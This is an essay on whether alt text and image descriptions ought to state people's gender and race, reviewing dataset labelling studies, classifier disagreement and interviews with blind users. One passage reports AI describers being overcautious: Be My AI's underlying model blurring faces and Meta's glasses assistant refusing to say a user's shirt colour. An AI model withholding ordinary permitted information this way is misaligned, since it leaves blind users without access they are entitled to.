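Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, trace the history of racial classification in United States law. A 1790 law allowed any "free white person" to become a citizen after living in the country for two years. In 1922, the Supreme Court ruled against Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not "Caucasian". A year later it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Amritsar, on the grounds that he was Caucasian but not white. A describer could not have told from a photograph of either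 man which test the court would apply.

The census changed its categories too. In 1870 and 1880 it counted people of mixed ancestry as "mulatto", and in 1890 it added "quadroon" for people who were one-quarter Black. It dropped both categories in 1900, brought back "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and dropped it permanently in 1930, in line with the "one-drop rule" that any African ancestry made a person "Negro". A woman with one Black grandparent could have belonged to three of these categories in 40 years, though her ancestry hadn't changed. Since 2000, people have been able to choose more than one race.

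The biggest change came in 1960, when the census began asking people to identify their own race. Before then, interviewers had identified it for them, largely from their appearance. Hanna and colleagues attribute the change to the 1950 census's large undercount of non-white people and to growing pressure from the civil rights movement. One sociologist calls the change a "fundamental redefinition of race". A describer who labels strangers' race by sight is using the same method as the pre-1960 interviewers.

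Because of this history, Benthall and Haynes deny that racial labels are ground truth about a person. They treat a label as a record of one person classifying another, and they want datasets to note who did it, when, and under what circumstances. Captions rarely include this information. The caption "a Black woman with short grey hair" presents "Black" and "grey" as if both were equally plain to see. Critics call this reification, which means treating a category that people made as if it were part of nature. *Facing Identity* (2024) makes the related complaint that facial-analysis software gives "faux legitimacy" to one culturally specific way of seeing faces.

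Part of this worry comes from the history of statistics. Francis Galton, a major figure in early social statistics, was a eugenicist who used statistics to argue that Europeans were superior. Hanna and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to equate race with visible features, and to be careful about measuring faces at all. Hanley and colleagues suggest that people in a society where nearly everyone had similar skin might have no reason to have words for its tone. Skin tone stands out elsewhere because people have long used it to sort each other.

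Some uses of racial labels may still be justified. American civil rights law relies on the same categories that segregation did, because officials cannot detect discrimination against Black people without knowing who is Black. Benthall and Haynes argue that engineers will reproduce existing inequality if their systems ignore race, but will help to entrench racial categories if their systems use them. They propose that software instead look for groups that are segregated in practice, using data on appearance, class and ancestry, and then treat those groups fairly without using racial categories.

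Hanna and colleagues doubt that sorting people into unnamed groups would work, because people would interpret the groups as races anyway. Describers who write "dark brown skin" to avoid "Black" face a similar difficulty. A bank could at least try leaving its customer groups unnamed, but a describer has to use words.

### How image databases define race

Engineers had to choose racial categories before they could train software to recognise them. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases that appeared in 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 33 labelled every image by gender, and 15 of those also labelled every image by race. Only six of the 15 explained how the racial labels were assigned, and only three of the six cited a source for the categories. Many of the databases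 did document lighting and camera angles in detail.

Nearly all the databases used the same two gender labels, as Keyes had found in engineering papers, but they had no common scheme for race. One database had two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", and another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". A third recorded skin type. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs that is no longer available, used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and claimed that these were "all the major races in the world". Scheuerman and colleagues did not find such terms in any other database. They reviewed documentation and did not check the labels themselves, so their study shows how little the makers explained, but not how many labels the people pictured would have disputed.

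The team behind one database, MORPH, did describe how it handled difficult cases. The photographs came from public records, and 33 people had different races recorded on different pictures. For some, the team kept the race that appeared on at least half of the person's pictures. For others, team members looked at the photographs and chose a race if there was wide agreement among them. When they couldn't guess, as with some people of mixed race, they wrote "Other". These decisions became part of the database's ground truth.

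### Testing four datasets against each other

Khan and Fu measured how much such differences matter. They took four datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) that researchers use to check whether software treats racial groups equally. All four sort faces into roughly the same categories: Black, white, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, so that it would learn that dataset's unwritten rules, then tested it on the other three.

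Every classifier did worse on the other datasets than on the one it was trained on. The one trained on BFW matched 90% of the labels on held-out faces from BFW, but an average of 72% on the other datasets. The one trained on LAOFIW dropped the least, from 81% to 77%. These scores are still far better than guessing among four categories, and Khan and Fu accept that the datasets share a core of common rules.

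The classifiers might have disagreed only because each was trained on different faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a separate classifier on each third. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with each other more than the four original classifiers did, even though they were trained on far fewer pictures. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because thirds of one dataset also share photographic sources, which could make their classifiers agree more.

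The classifiers' agreement on racial categories, measured by Fleiss's kappa, averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the disagreements were concentrated on particular people. If one classifier labels someone white and another labels them South Asian, the classifiers are therefore likely to disagree about that person's next photograph too.

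Khan and Fu collected small sets of pictures of people from eight ethnic groups and measured how well the four classifiers agreed about them.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

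Khan and Fu think the datasets encode stereotypes. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so if the "Black" pictures came mainly from the United States, the classifiers would recognise Gambians as Black more readily than Ethiopians. On this explanation, the high agreement about Black faces reflects a narrow idea of who is Black. Each group has fewer than 50 faces, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap between Koreans and Filipinos is too wide to dismiss easily.

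Better software would only learn each dataset's rules more accurately. The four categories also have no obvious place for people from the Middle East or for Indigenous Americans. Vision-language models are less restricted, since they can write "Filipino" or leave race out. But they learn from captions by many people who followed their own unwritten rules, and tests of four-way classifiers don't measure how consistently these models use racial terms.

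The inconsistency also affects some people much more than others. Nearly any describer would probably describe Ellis as Black, but describers are far more likely to choose different words for a Balochi or Sardinian speaker.

### When only some people get a race

The simplest policy, leaving race out, can remove important information, even if racial labels are unreliable and have such a history. Hanley and colleagues quote the guidelines of Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian design museum in New York, which warn against omitting race because of embarrassment: "instincts for political correctness tend to inadvertently result in redacting information". For example, in 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. Captioning a photograph of them "Four people sit at a lunch counter" would omit the reason it was taken.

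Leaving race out of a description can support colour-blindness, the idea that people should behave as if race made no difference. Many readers will also imagine a white person if most people in pictures are white, or if those readers are used to hearing about race only when someone isn't white.

Describers make this worse when they mention race selectively. Suppose a website has pictures of 80 white people and 20 Black people, and its describer mentions race for 15 of the Black people and none of the white people. Of the 85 captions that just say "a person", 80 (94%) are about white people. A blind reader who notices the pattern will take "a person" to mean a white person, and will be wrong about the other five Black people. If the describer instead mentioned race for three-quarters of each group, the captions without it would be about 20 white people and five Black people. That is 80% white,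 the same share as on the whole website, so readers could infer nothing from the omission.

There is evidence that people caption pictures selectively in this way. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), Emiel van Miltenburg studied a collection of about 30,000 photographs with captions by paid online workers. He found that the workers hardly ever called a white baby white but mentioned race or ethnicity much more often when a baby was Black or Asian. The workers were not writing for blind readers, and might have chosen differently if they had been. But developers have used such captions to train captioning software, which can then mention race just as selectively.

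In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Wolfe and Caliskan found a similar pattern in CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits a picture. They compared its scores for "a photo of a person" with its scores for phrases that named a race or ethnicity. The "person" phrase scored highest for 47.9% of white people, and for no more than 5% of people in any other group. CLIP doesn't write captions, and developers have long since moved on to more capable models, so those percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model mentions race unprompted. Researchers could measure that fairly easily by giving a model photographs of people who had stated their race, asking for ordinary alt text, and counting how often it mentioned race for each group.

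A cautious rule, such as Facebook's requirement of extra confidence before mentioning race, can unintentionally produce the same bias. In Khan and Fu's tests, the classifiers agreed most about Black faces and least about white ones. If a captioning system's confidence followed the same pattern, the label "Black" would pass a high threshold more often than "white" would. Even if every published label were correct, the system would more often describe white people simply as "people".

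A rule to mention race only when it is relevant carries a similar risk, because describers may not think of whiteness as relevant to anything. If the union's editor decides that Ellis's race matters in a picture about equal pay, then the race of the white man who spoke after her presumably matters too. His caption should then call him white, and the editor should ask him first, as with Ellis.

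## What do blind readers lose when gender and race are left out?

Suppose the union has a web page with photographs of the ten people who spoke at its meetings last year, and nine of them are white men. Sighted members notice this quickly, and some write in to complain. If every caption begins "A person speaks", a blind member can read the whole page without learning that nearly all the speakers were white men, and so wouldn't know to complain.

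### The case for equal access

Alt text exists to give people who can't see a picture what everyone else gets from it. Sighted visitors to the union's page get an impression of each speaker's gender and race from the photos. The union doesn't hide the speakers' faces, so leaving gender and race out of the captions withholds that impression only from blind visitors.

When the union leaves out gender and race, a sighted editor decides what blind adults may know about a public photograph, even if the union says it is being polite or wants to spare its readers the habit of sorting people. Some blind readers might use the information badly, but so might sighted visitors. The omission is paternalistic because nobody proposes to protect sighted visitors from the same information.

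Tracey, one of the 25 screen reader users whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, said that if sighted people get clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information". Tracey thought that leaving such information out might also encourage the belief that blind people don't need it or don't base judgements on it. Eleven of the 25 often wondered what people looked like and wanted to be able to find out, but ten of them generally felt embarrassed to ask. If the union left out race and gender but answered questions on request, blind readers would still have to make an awkward request that sighted readers never have to make.

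Blind people have made the same complaint about software. During testing of Be My AI, an assistant that describes photographs, the underlying OpenAI model sometimes blurred faces or left out facial descriptions for privacy reasons. A company statement quoted by Redmond called this "frustrating and disappointing" for users who hoped to get what a sighted person gets "from just looking around". In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, Be My Eyes said that it had to follow privacy law but that it also represented its users' desire to know as much as possible about the world, "Including faces."

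Perez (2024), a blind user of Meta's camera glasses, reports in *Big flaw with Meta AI and the glasses* that the assistant would briefly describe Perez in a mirror but refused to give details such as the colour of Perez's shirt. Perez attributed this to excessive concern for privacy, though the refusal did not clearly protect anyone's privacy.

### Does silence keep blind people free of race?

The legal scholar Osagie Obasogie interviewed people who have never been able to see. In *Can a Blind Person Be a Racist?* (2013), an excerpt adapted from his book *Blinded by Sight*, he reports that they understand race visually, as sighted people do, and that this affects where they live and whom they date. This is evidence against the hope, held by some sighted people, that blindness protects people from thinking about race. If it did, a caption that mentions race would spoil something valuable.

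*Do Blind People See Race?* (2010), an earlier article on the same research, explains the method. Obasogie interviewed 110 blind people, mostly by telephone, and kept the 59 who had been totally blind since birth, so that nobody's idea of race could come from visual memories. When Obasogie asked what race was, most of them mentioned skin colour or other visible features. A smaller group of sighted people gave much the same answers.

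The blind respondents had learned this from family and friends. One man, Michael, recalled that while he was talking to somebody, another person would come and tell him the race of the person he was talking to. More than half used accents and speech patterns to estimate race. Some no longer trusted voices after making embarrassing mistakes, but still guessed from them. A handful believed they could identify race by smell. Another respondent, Mickey, said that sighted people sometimes imagine the blind could lead them to "a kind of Star Trek race-blind society", but that blind people have the same prejudices and misconceptions as anybody else.

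Obasogie found participants through other participants and online mailing lists, so the interviews can't show how common each view is among blind people. But they make it very unlikely that leaving race out of captions keeps blind readers unaware of it. Those readers already have the concept, and without a description they have to judge race from voices, names and what other people tell them.

The interviews also give some support to critics of racial labels. If blind people learn to pay attention to race because others keep pointing it out, describing someone as "a Black woman" in a caption points it out again. The union could reasonably worry about reinforcing racial categories this way. But sighted visitors can also notice race in the photographs it publishes, so the concern applies to all visitors and doesn't explain why only blind visitors should go without this information.

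### Twenty-five people with an interest on both sides

Bennett's team interviewed 17 people of colour and 11 trans or non-binary people, with three people belonging to both groups. Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented their identity, and 13 said this had affected them badly. Those 13 included nine of the 11 trans and non-binary participants but only four of the 17 people of colour. One participant, Aqua, had put a lot of effort into teaching people to write image descriptions, and found it painful when people misgendered Aqua in them.

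Leaving out gender or race can also misrepresent people. Sophie, who is Indian, said that blind people regularly assume she is white because of how she talks. If a caption doesn't mention her race, those readers may keep their assumption.

The participants described four situations in which they particularly wanted to know what others looked like.

| Situation | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
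| Identity is the topic of a conversation | 19 | An activist told a DeafBlind man that he was arguing with her in a typically male way. He hadn't known that she was a woman. |
| Learning who appears in the media | 13 | A woman with wavy, frizzy hair wanted to know whether the people advertising a hair product had hair like hers. |
| "Reading a room", to decide what to share and to find people like oneself | 12 | Sophie found out late that a colleague was Black, and thought they might have talked about race and pay much earlier. |
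| Looking for a particular perspective | 10 | A woman had to search several blogs and websites to find out whether a product came from a Black-owned business. |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different numbers for the two middle rows, 12 for the media and 13 for reading a room. The difference hardly matters, because in all four situations participants wanted to know about gender or race to help them do something, such as avoid an argument or choose a shampoo.

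They were much less forthcoming about themselves. Of the 22 who posted photos at least once a month, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities. Most of the others were posting for friends who already knew these details, so this was not necessarily a double standard. Sixteen said they would consider describing their appearance in a post about race, gender or disability, and 11 would consider it in a public post. The union's photograph of Ellis, who was speaking in public about equal pay, meets both conditions.

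Several participants didn't want every caption to mention appearance. Sophie worried about overemphasis, since a sighted person may look at a photo without paying attention to anyone's race, while a reader can't avoid a word in a short caption. Marvelette feared that such captions would embolden racist or transphobic blind people, though she didn't think this justified keeping the information from blind people in general. Yvonne worried that if audiences come to expect everyone to describe themselves, minorities may feel pressure to reveal more than they want to. She thought this was unfair, since the information matters so much only because of prejudices those people aren't responsible for.

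Yvonne's concern is the hardest of these to answer. Describers can reduce overemphasis by mentioning appearance less often, but the usual remedy for bad guesses about identity is to ask people, and asking creates the pressure that concerns Yvonne. An editor who asks Ellis how the caption should describe her therefore has to make it easy for her to decline.

### Six for release, nine for waiting, ten doubtful

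At the time of these interviews, most automatic descriptions didn't mention race or gender. Microsoft's app Seeing AI, which guessed people's gender and age, was an exception. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried it out of curiosity, and the app sometimes described Creo as a happy 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a happy 50-year-old man.

Bennett's team asked participants to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation. Six wanted companies to release automated descriptions of people's appearance and improve them later. Nine wanted companies to wait, but hoped that better design would eventually make release acceptable. Ten doubted that software should describe people's appearance at all, given how much discrimination exists in society.

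Parker wanted to go ahead even if some of the identities were wrong: "I favor something rather than nothing." Those who wanted to wait replied that a blind reader may have no other source of information about an image, so a biased description could spread prejudice unchecked. Sincere added that an automatic description often gives a blind person their first idea of a photo, which takes effort to unlearn after a sighted person corrects it. Tracey, who had asked for comparable information, also dreaded having to correct the software after every upload. Others objected to releasing a product with known harms just because it was for disabled people, and said access technology should get as careful an ethical review as any other technology.

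More testing could address most of those concerns, but it wouldn't satisfy many of the ten sceptics. Taylor pointed out that two people who look the same may have different genders and races, which software could not know. Other sceptics feared what companies would do with the data. Bennett and colleagues advised against automated descriptions of appearance for the time being, and suggested that software help human describers instead, for instance by prompting them to consider what they actually know about a person.

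These numbers are weak evidence about blind people in general. Bennett recruited participants through her own contacts, especially leaders of activist groups, partly because people who had told only some audiences about their gender needed to be able to trust her. The researchers acknowledge that participants were probably more comfortable discussing identity, and more aware of bias in AI, than a random sample would have been. Fifteen mentioned such bias before the interviewer did. The interviewer raised it with the rest, which may have made them more cautious too. The study included no blind people who were both white and cisgender. They have less to fear from a wrong label and may be keener on release.

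### How the wish varies from one website to another

An earlier study did not select participants by race or gender. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people, aged 18 to 67, about images in seven settings: news, social networks, online shops, employers' websites, dating sites, work documents and electronic publications. Participants opened several of these on their own phones and showed the researchers what they found. The title comes from a woman's complaint that Facebook sometimes told her only "person, shoes, and trees".

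In Stangl and colleagues' study, participants wanted to know people's gender in five of the seven settings, and their race or the diversity of a group in five. Tattoos and hairstyles came up in only one. The researchers counted a detail as wanted if at least one participant thought it important, because they were studying the range of people's wishes, not how common each was. So interest in gender and race isn't limited to one kind of website, but the study doesn't show that most blind readers share it.

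One participant wanted news captions to mention race to help keep journalists accountable for racial profiling. Another wanted to know whether the board members pictured on an employer's website were "a bunch of white guys". Some wanted to know a person's race or skin tone on a dating site, but their answers were hypothetical because none of the 28 participants had ever visited one.

Participants held three views on whether descriptions should mention race. Some wanted it included when the picture accompanied a story about social justice or culture. Others wanted it included wherever sighted people could see it, as a matter of equal access. A third group doubted that anyone could determine race from a picture, and thought perhaps only the person pictured could say. The first two groups disagree about when race is salient, which a describer can try to judge from the setting, but the third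 group's doubt applies in every setting.

The American Council of the Blind, an organisation of blind people, has taken a position close to that of the first group. *The Rhetoric of Description*, by Price and Bahl, quotes the council's 2010 guidelines for audio description, the spoken narration that accompanies films and performances. Under these guidelines, describers should identify race when it is "known and vital", and in that case should give the skin colour of all the main characters, so that white doesn't become the default. Because race has to be "known", the council was asking for relevant information but not for guesses.

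### What has changed now that readers can ask an app

Participants in both studies mostly had to imagine automated descriptions of race and gender, but blind people now routinely use AI to describe pictures. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Innovation for Access* (2026) found that 79% of its blind and low-vision participants used AI for visual description. Of these users, 78% had it describe photographs, compared with 42% of sighted users. Some also asked about the mood of the people in the photos.

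For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, which by then described people's gender, age and ethnicity. One woman enjoyed hearing that her friend was East Asian. She said blind people don't always know such things and added, "I'd like access to it."

Three participants reported problems with gender. The app got one person's gender wrong because it mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair, and it called a woman with short hair "a person". Xie and colleagues treat the second case as a shortcoming, as did the user who reported it, but someone who objects to guessing gender from hair would say the app was right. Better models have since replaced the GPT-4 version these participants used and probably make fewer errors like the first, but greater accuracy won't settle whether "a person" is a mistake.

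The bigger change is that readers can now ask questions themselves. Eleven of the 14 used the app's "ask more" feature, and seven of them asked about people's expressions, clothes or actions. This partly answers Sophie's worry about overemphasis, because a description can leave out race unless the reader asks about it. Asking an app also spares readers the embarrassment of asking a person. The answer goes only to the reader who asked, so it doesn't create a public caption that search engines can find. But the person pictured has even less control than before, because they can't read the answer or correct it.

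Readers may also find it hard to tell when the answer is wrong. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that blind users treated AI descriptions with "calibrated skepticism" because they generally couldn't check them. Checking was easiest when they already knew something about the subject, so they can catch a mistake about an old friend but probably not about a stranger, whose appearance they are most likely to ask about. Scepticism may also fade with use. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes that participants in Gonzalez Penuela's two-week diary study came to trust their app more and began using it for things as important as medical records.

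In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind participants said that they work out what is in front of them by discussing it with sighted people, and that AI tools limited their ability to challenge an answer. Follow-up questions help, but a model's answer to "Are you sure she's a woman?" can be based only on the same photograph.

More information about looks can also hurt the person who asked for it. In an article republished by The Financial Express, a blind writer describes showing an AI app a photograph, hoping to hear about beautiful skin. The app replied that the skin did not look like the "almost perfect" skin in beauty advertisements, and the writer's dissatisfaction felt "crushingly real". This doesn't justify withholding such descriptions from blind adults, since sighted people can also feel unhappy looking in a mirror. But the app added a judgement that a mirror would not have given.

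### The category, or the clues?

The same distinction applies to gender and race. A photograph of Ellis doesn't label either one. Sighted visitors see her face, hair, build and clothes, and may conclude from these that she is a woman, be unsure, or never think about it. If equal access means giving blind readers what sighted visitors have, it seems to require describing those features and letting readers draw their own conclusions.

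Tracey wanted comparable information in a form that was "not overly prescriptive", and nearly all of Bennett's participants preferred appearance terms when the describer didn't know the person. One of the Be My AI users objected when the app called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". *Cripping AI* (2026) similarly argues that visual AI in general should support blind people's own ways of making sense of things and avoid imposing a single one.

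However, a caption that lists a few features gives a blind reader weaker evidence than a photograph gives a sighted person, and more work to do. Sighted people recognise a face faster than they could list its features, and they use far more detail than any caption could hold. The listed features may also mean less to someone who has never seen. One of Obasogie's respondents didn't know exactly what "black" meant, except that it meant not white and not Asian. For such a reader, "dark brown skin" may be less informative than "Black", which connects with everything else they have heard about race. Two of Bennett's participants argued that if a sighted describer has made an assumption about someone's identity, the describer should share it.

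Which of these a reader needs depends on the purpose. To notice that nine of the union's ten speakers are white men, the blind member needs to know what other visitors take the speakers to be. A list of ten hairstyles and skin tones would make this hard to notice. For other purposes, a reader needs to know a person's actual race. Jay, another of Bennett's participants, heard from a sighted friend about an online post containing a word that people of colour use among themselves. The friend thought this was fine because the person who had posted it was a person of colour. If Jay had seen the post without knowing this, Jay would probably have challenged the person. But if the friend was going by a photograph, he could have been mistaken, because sighted people can only guess someone's race from a photograph.

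Equal access therefore supports telling blind readers how a person appears, including apparent gender or race when sighted people would see one, with as much uncertainty as sighted people ought to have. Stating a guess as fact would go beyond equal access, because sighted people don't know that fact either.

Taken too literally, the principle of equal access would also require describers to repeat sighted people's mistakes. If the speaker in the photograph is a man whom most sighted visitors take for a woman, the description would have to say "a woman". Even the eleven participants who argued for access to appearance said that it did not justify hurtful descriptions. If the union knows that he is a man, and he is happy for it to say so, "a man" is better. Blind visitors then learn his gender, which most sighted visitors get wrong, and lose nothing they could reasonably want.

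### When the person pictured objects

The interests of the blind reader and the person pictured sometimes only seem to conflict. Asher, a trans student whose adviser takes him for a woman, doesn't want his department's website to call him a man. Sighted visitors can't tell from his photograph that he is a man, so a blind reader who demands the same information they get isn't demanding to be told. The department can therefore keep his secret without treating anyone unequally.

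A conflict arises when the person in a photograph doesn't want blind readers told what sighted readers can see. Suppose Ellis lets the union use her photograph but asks it not to mention her gender or race, perhaps because she wants visitors to think of her first as an expert on pay. The union can put her expertise first and use her own words for anything else. But if it leaves out her gender and race entirely, sighted visitors will still form an impression of both, but blind visitors won't. Ellis has a strong claim to choose the words, but a much weaker claim to decide that only sighted people may know. If she doesn't want anybody to form an impression of her gender or race, the union can take the photograph down, which treats all its visitors alike.

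The objection to including gender and race is stronger if the description puts the person pictured at risk. Captions are easy to search, so somebody hiding from a violent relative, for example, may have good reason to keep a full description off the web. Blind readers still lose information, but that loss is smaller than the danger. An app that answers one person's question privately may reduce the conflict if the company doesn't keep or share the answer.

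Twenty-four of Bennett's 25 participants thought that automated descriptions would be ethical only if the people pictured could control how the software described them and choose whether it analysed them at all. The participants were blind people who wanted better descriptions, so their view counts against the idea that access always comes first. Many of them had also been mislabelled themselves, so other blind readers might accept fewer restrictions. When someone opts out of automated analysis, only blind people go without the information, unless a human writes a description.

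That leaves people whom nobody can ask. A website may have hundreds of blind readers, but satisfying their curiosity doesn't obviously justify seriously harming the one person in a picture. Usually less is at stake on both sides. If a stranger is walking a dog in the background of a park photograph, blind readers lose very little when the caption says "a person", and even a small risk of misgendering is enough reason to say it. On the union's page, they would lose the most important fact about the pictures, which is that nine of the ten speakers appear to be white men. The editor could include that fact so that the blind member could write in to complain about it, as everyone else can.

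## What can a description say instead?

The editor can add a line to the page noting that nine of the ten speakers appear to be white men, but each photograph still needs its own caption. Instead of deciding from Robin Ellis's looks that she is a Black woman, the editor could describe her visible features, use her own words, give her name, or say that this is a guess. The caption could also be short and let readers ask for more.

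### Grey hair, brown skin and a suit

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users, and 24 preferred descriptions of appearance when the describer can't confirm how a person identifies, or when the person doesn't want the whole audience to know. Two participants, Taylor and Aqua, run Facebook groups that help people write image descriptions, and their advice matched what most of the others wanted. They suggest describing skin tone and hairstyle instead of race, and clothing, accessories and hairstyle instead of gender. For disability, they suggest mentioning equipment such as a white cane.

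Hanley and colleagues think this approach is popular because it respects the freedom of both the person described and the reader. Ellis can still say for herself what she is, or choose not to. Blind readers can work out her gender and race from the details, or ignore the question, just as sighted visitors can. Their conclusions also stay private, whereas Ellis may see a published label.

Fryer's article on audio description, *Erasure or over-exposure?*, gives another reason, citing a 1986 essay on stigma. The essay argues that people more easily feel that someone is fundamentally different when they put her in a category ("she is a redhead") than when they mention a feature ("she has red hair"). "A person with dark brown skin" should therefore create less distance than "a Black person", though the essay is about stigma in general, not captions.

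Appearance terms don't help much if the pronouns still indicate gender. Xie and colleagues quote a description from the app Be My AI that begins "His hair falls past his ears", where "his" adds a gender to a visible detail. Fryer suggests choosing a neutral noun for what someone does, such as "dancer" or "performer". "A speaker with short grey hair" is more informative than "a person with short grey hair", and it mentions Ellis's role first.

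Appearance terms also have a drawback for some of the people they are meant to protect. A few of Bennett's trans and non-binary participants wanted describers to get their gender right because this would affirm who they are, which a list of clothes can't do.

### What readers make of red nail polish

A caption has room for only a few of the cues that sighted people use to judge gender, usually obvious ones such as clothes, hair and jewellery. Hanley and colleagues point out that whoever picks these details still strongly influences what readers conclude. An editor who assumes that a speaker is a woman may mention the earrings and leave out the broad shoulders, without noticing that this leads blind readers to the same conclusion.

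In their example, a caption mentions only a "person" and "red nail polish", so readers have only the nail polish to judge gender by. In an invented crowd of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 200 of the women and ten of the men wear red nail polish. Readers who assume that anyone with red nail polish is a woman will be right 200 times out of 210, or about 95% of the time. For them, the caption works almost like the word "woman", and it misleads them about all ten men, even though a sighted visitor might see that one of those men also has a beard.

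He is still better off than if the caption had called him a woman, because every word about him is true and the editor can correct the impression by mentioning his beard. Details also affect how readers interpret other details. Hanley and colleagues suggest that readers may draw one conclusion from "long hair" and another from "long hair" with "guitar". Describers should therefore consider what the details imply together, and whether they have chosen any of them as a code for "woman".

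Appearance terms don't free a caption from racial categories, because those categories affect which features people think to mention. The editor thinks of mentioning Ellis's skin tone, but not the width of her forehead, because people have long used skin tone to sort each other by race. Still, "dark brown skin" claims less than "Black", and it would remain correct even if Ellis's ancestry were quite different from what readers imagine.

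### Light, dark and ten shades between

Skin tone is the hardest feature to describe. Some of Bennett's participants of colour worried that "light" and "dark" encourage colourism, which means treating people with lighter skin better, often within the same racial group. They also thought such short phrases hide the variety of skin tones and features. Marvelette tells blind people that she has "caramel, Brown skin" because she has met white blind people who don't realise how many shades of brown there are. Hoang considered skin tone useful but ambiguous, and asked of "medium skin tone", "If you don't have color perception, what does that mean?"

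Professional describers have trouble with this too. Fryer reports on an analysis of 26 audio introductions from the archive of the British charity VocalEyes. Blind theatregoers hear these descriptions before a play. The describers used a wide range of adjectives for white skin and a much smaller range for black skin.

A standard scale for skin tone could help. Emoji come in five skin tones, and the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten. If describers match every face to one of the same ten tones, they describe white people's skin tone too, and two describers can check whether they agree about the same picture. Researchers can also use the scale to test whether software makes more mistakes about people with darker skin.

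But because the describer matches the swatch to a photograph, stage lights or camera settings could move Ellis a step or two along the scale from one picture to the next. "Tone 8 of 10" also means nothing to most listeners, so the describer has to translate it back into words like "dark". For people who have never seen colour, ten shades may be no more informative than two.

Kai, another participant, had this problem when making cartoon versions of herself on her phone. Ordinary emoji had only three or four darker figures, and none seemed right. Apple's Memoji made an accurate picture possible by letting her adjust the shade and undertones, but she couldn't tell which settings were accurate because she didn't know how cool her undertones were.

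A scale also doesn't establish what someone's skin tone indicates about their race. Marvelette pointed out that skin tone and racial identity don't always match, so she thinks it's important to say how you identify in discussions about race. A scale that runs from light to dark puts people in the same order that colourism does. A scale makes describers more consistent, but they still have to decide whether to include skin tone in the caption.

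### Using Ellis's own words

If the editor can reach Ellis, asking will avoid most of these problems. Bennett's participants always wanted to be described in the language they used about themselves. They thought anyone who knows the person should ask, or consult a reputable source. They accepted the gender on someone's social media profile as a substitute for asking.

Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. If the describer knows how the person identifies, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person", with the identities in the order the person prefers. If not, it can begin "a person with darker skin". For an audience of friends, it could simply be the person's name, Leila.

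Asking people takes time, but the union only has to write to ten speakers. A social media company can't write to everyone in its users' photos, though it could reuse what people have already entered in their profiles. Some participants suggested an opt-in feature that would add a person's stated pronouns to descriptions automatically. Others, who had told only some people their gender, wanted to control who could read which description.

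People describe themselves differently to different audiences. Several participants called themselves "brown" or "Black" in their own communities but "people of color" in mostly white or professional company. Self-descriptions can also go out of date. Danielle, a transgender woman, was still exploring her gender and didn't know if this was "where I will land yet". The editor should therefore tell Ellis where the caption will appear and make it easy for her to change it later.

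Words that performers choose for themselves can sound wrong when a describer says them. Fryer describes theatre companies that ask performers to fill in a questionnaire about their character's appearance, their ethnicity and their pronouns, so that the describer can use their words. But the performer Ebony Rose Dark can mention their own "big red lips and swinging hips" in a way that a describer can't. Fryer recommends saying that the words are the performer's, or recording the performer speaking them. In a caption, "who describes herself as a Black woman" also makes clear that the description is the person's own.

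People describing themselves also don't always mention what a sighted person would notice. In one film Fryer discusses, the director asked all the interviewees to describe themselves, and a member of a learning-disability theatre company said she was "really happy". Fryer argues that this may be more useful than her skin colour to someone who experiences the world mainly through senses other than sight. That may be true of many listeners, but a blind person who wants to know what sighted people can see would still have to ask someone.

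### Nine cartoon people with no opinions

Describers can't ask fictional characters about their gender, race or preferred words. *That's in the eye of the beholder* (2021) reports on a project in which 25 people with disabilities, some of them blind, helped write descriptions of nine fictional disabled characters. The researchers held nine focus groups and 19 interviews, and revised the descriptions as they went.

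Participants mostly wanted descriptions to stick to what was visible, for example by mentioning a white cane instead of calling someone "blind", but they found this unhelpful in some cases. One blind participant objected to calling a guide dog "a dog wearing a harness", since lots of dogs wear harnesses. "A service dog" was shorter and made the harness's purpose clear. Another thought that "medium dark skin tone" conveyed very little, and preferred to hear that someone "appears to be African American".

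How readers understand appearance terms also depends on what they already know. A sighted participant who didn't recognise "white cane" as the name of a mobility aid asked why the description called it white when part of it was green. Readers who know the term will conclude that the character is blind, so for them it is nearly as direct as the word "blind".

When the characters couldn't be consulted, many participants looked to the artist. They thought that if the artist had taken trouble to draw someone who wasn't white, the description should reflect that. This makes sense for a cartoon, because the artist decides who the character is. It doesn't apply to the union's photograph, because the photographer has no authority over Ellis's race or gender, though they may know why they took the picture.

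The project also gives describers a reason not to guess how people want to be described. Sixteen participants, all of whom had a disability, supplied written descriptions of themselves, and only three mentioned a disability. An editor who assumed they wanted their disability in the caption would have been wrong about most of them, at least on that occasion.

### A name, and the price of getting it from a face

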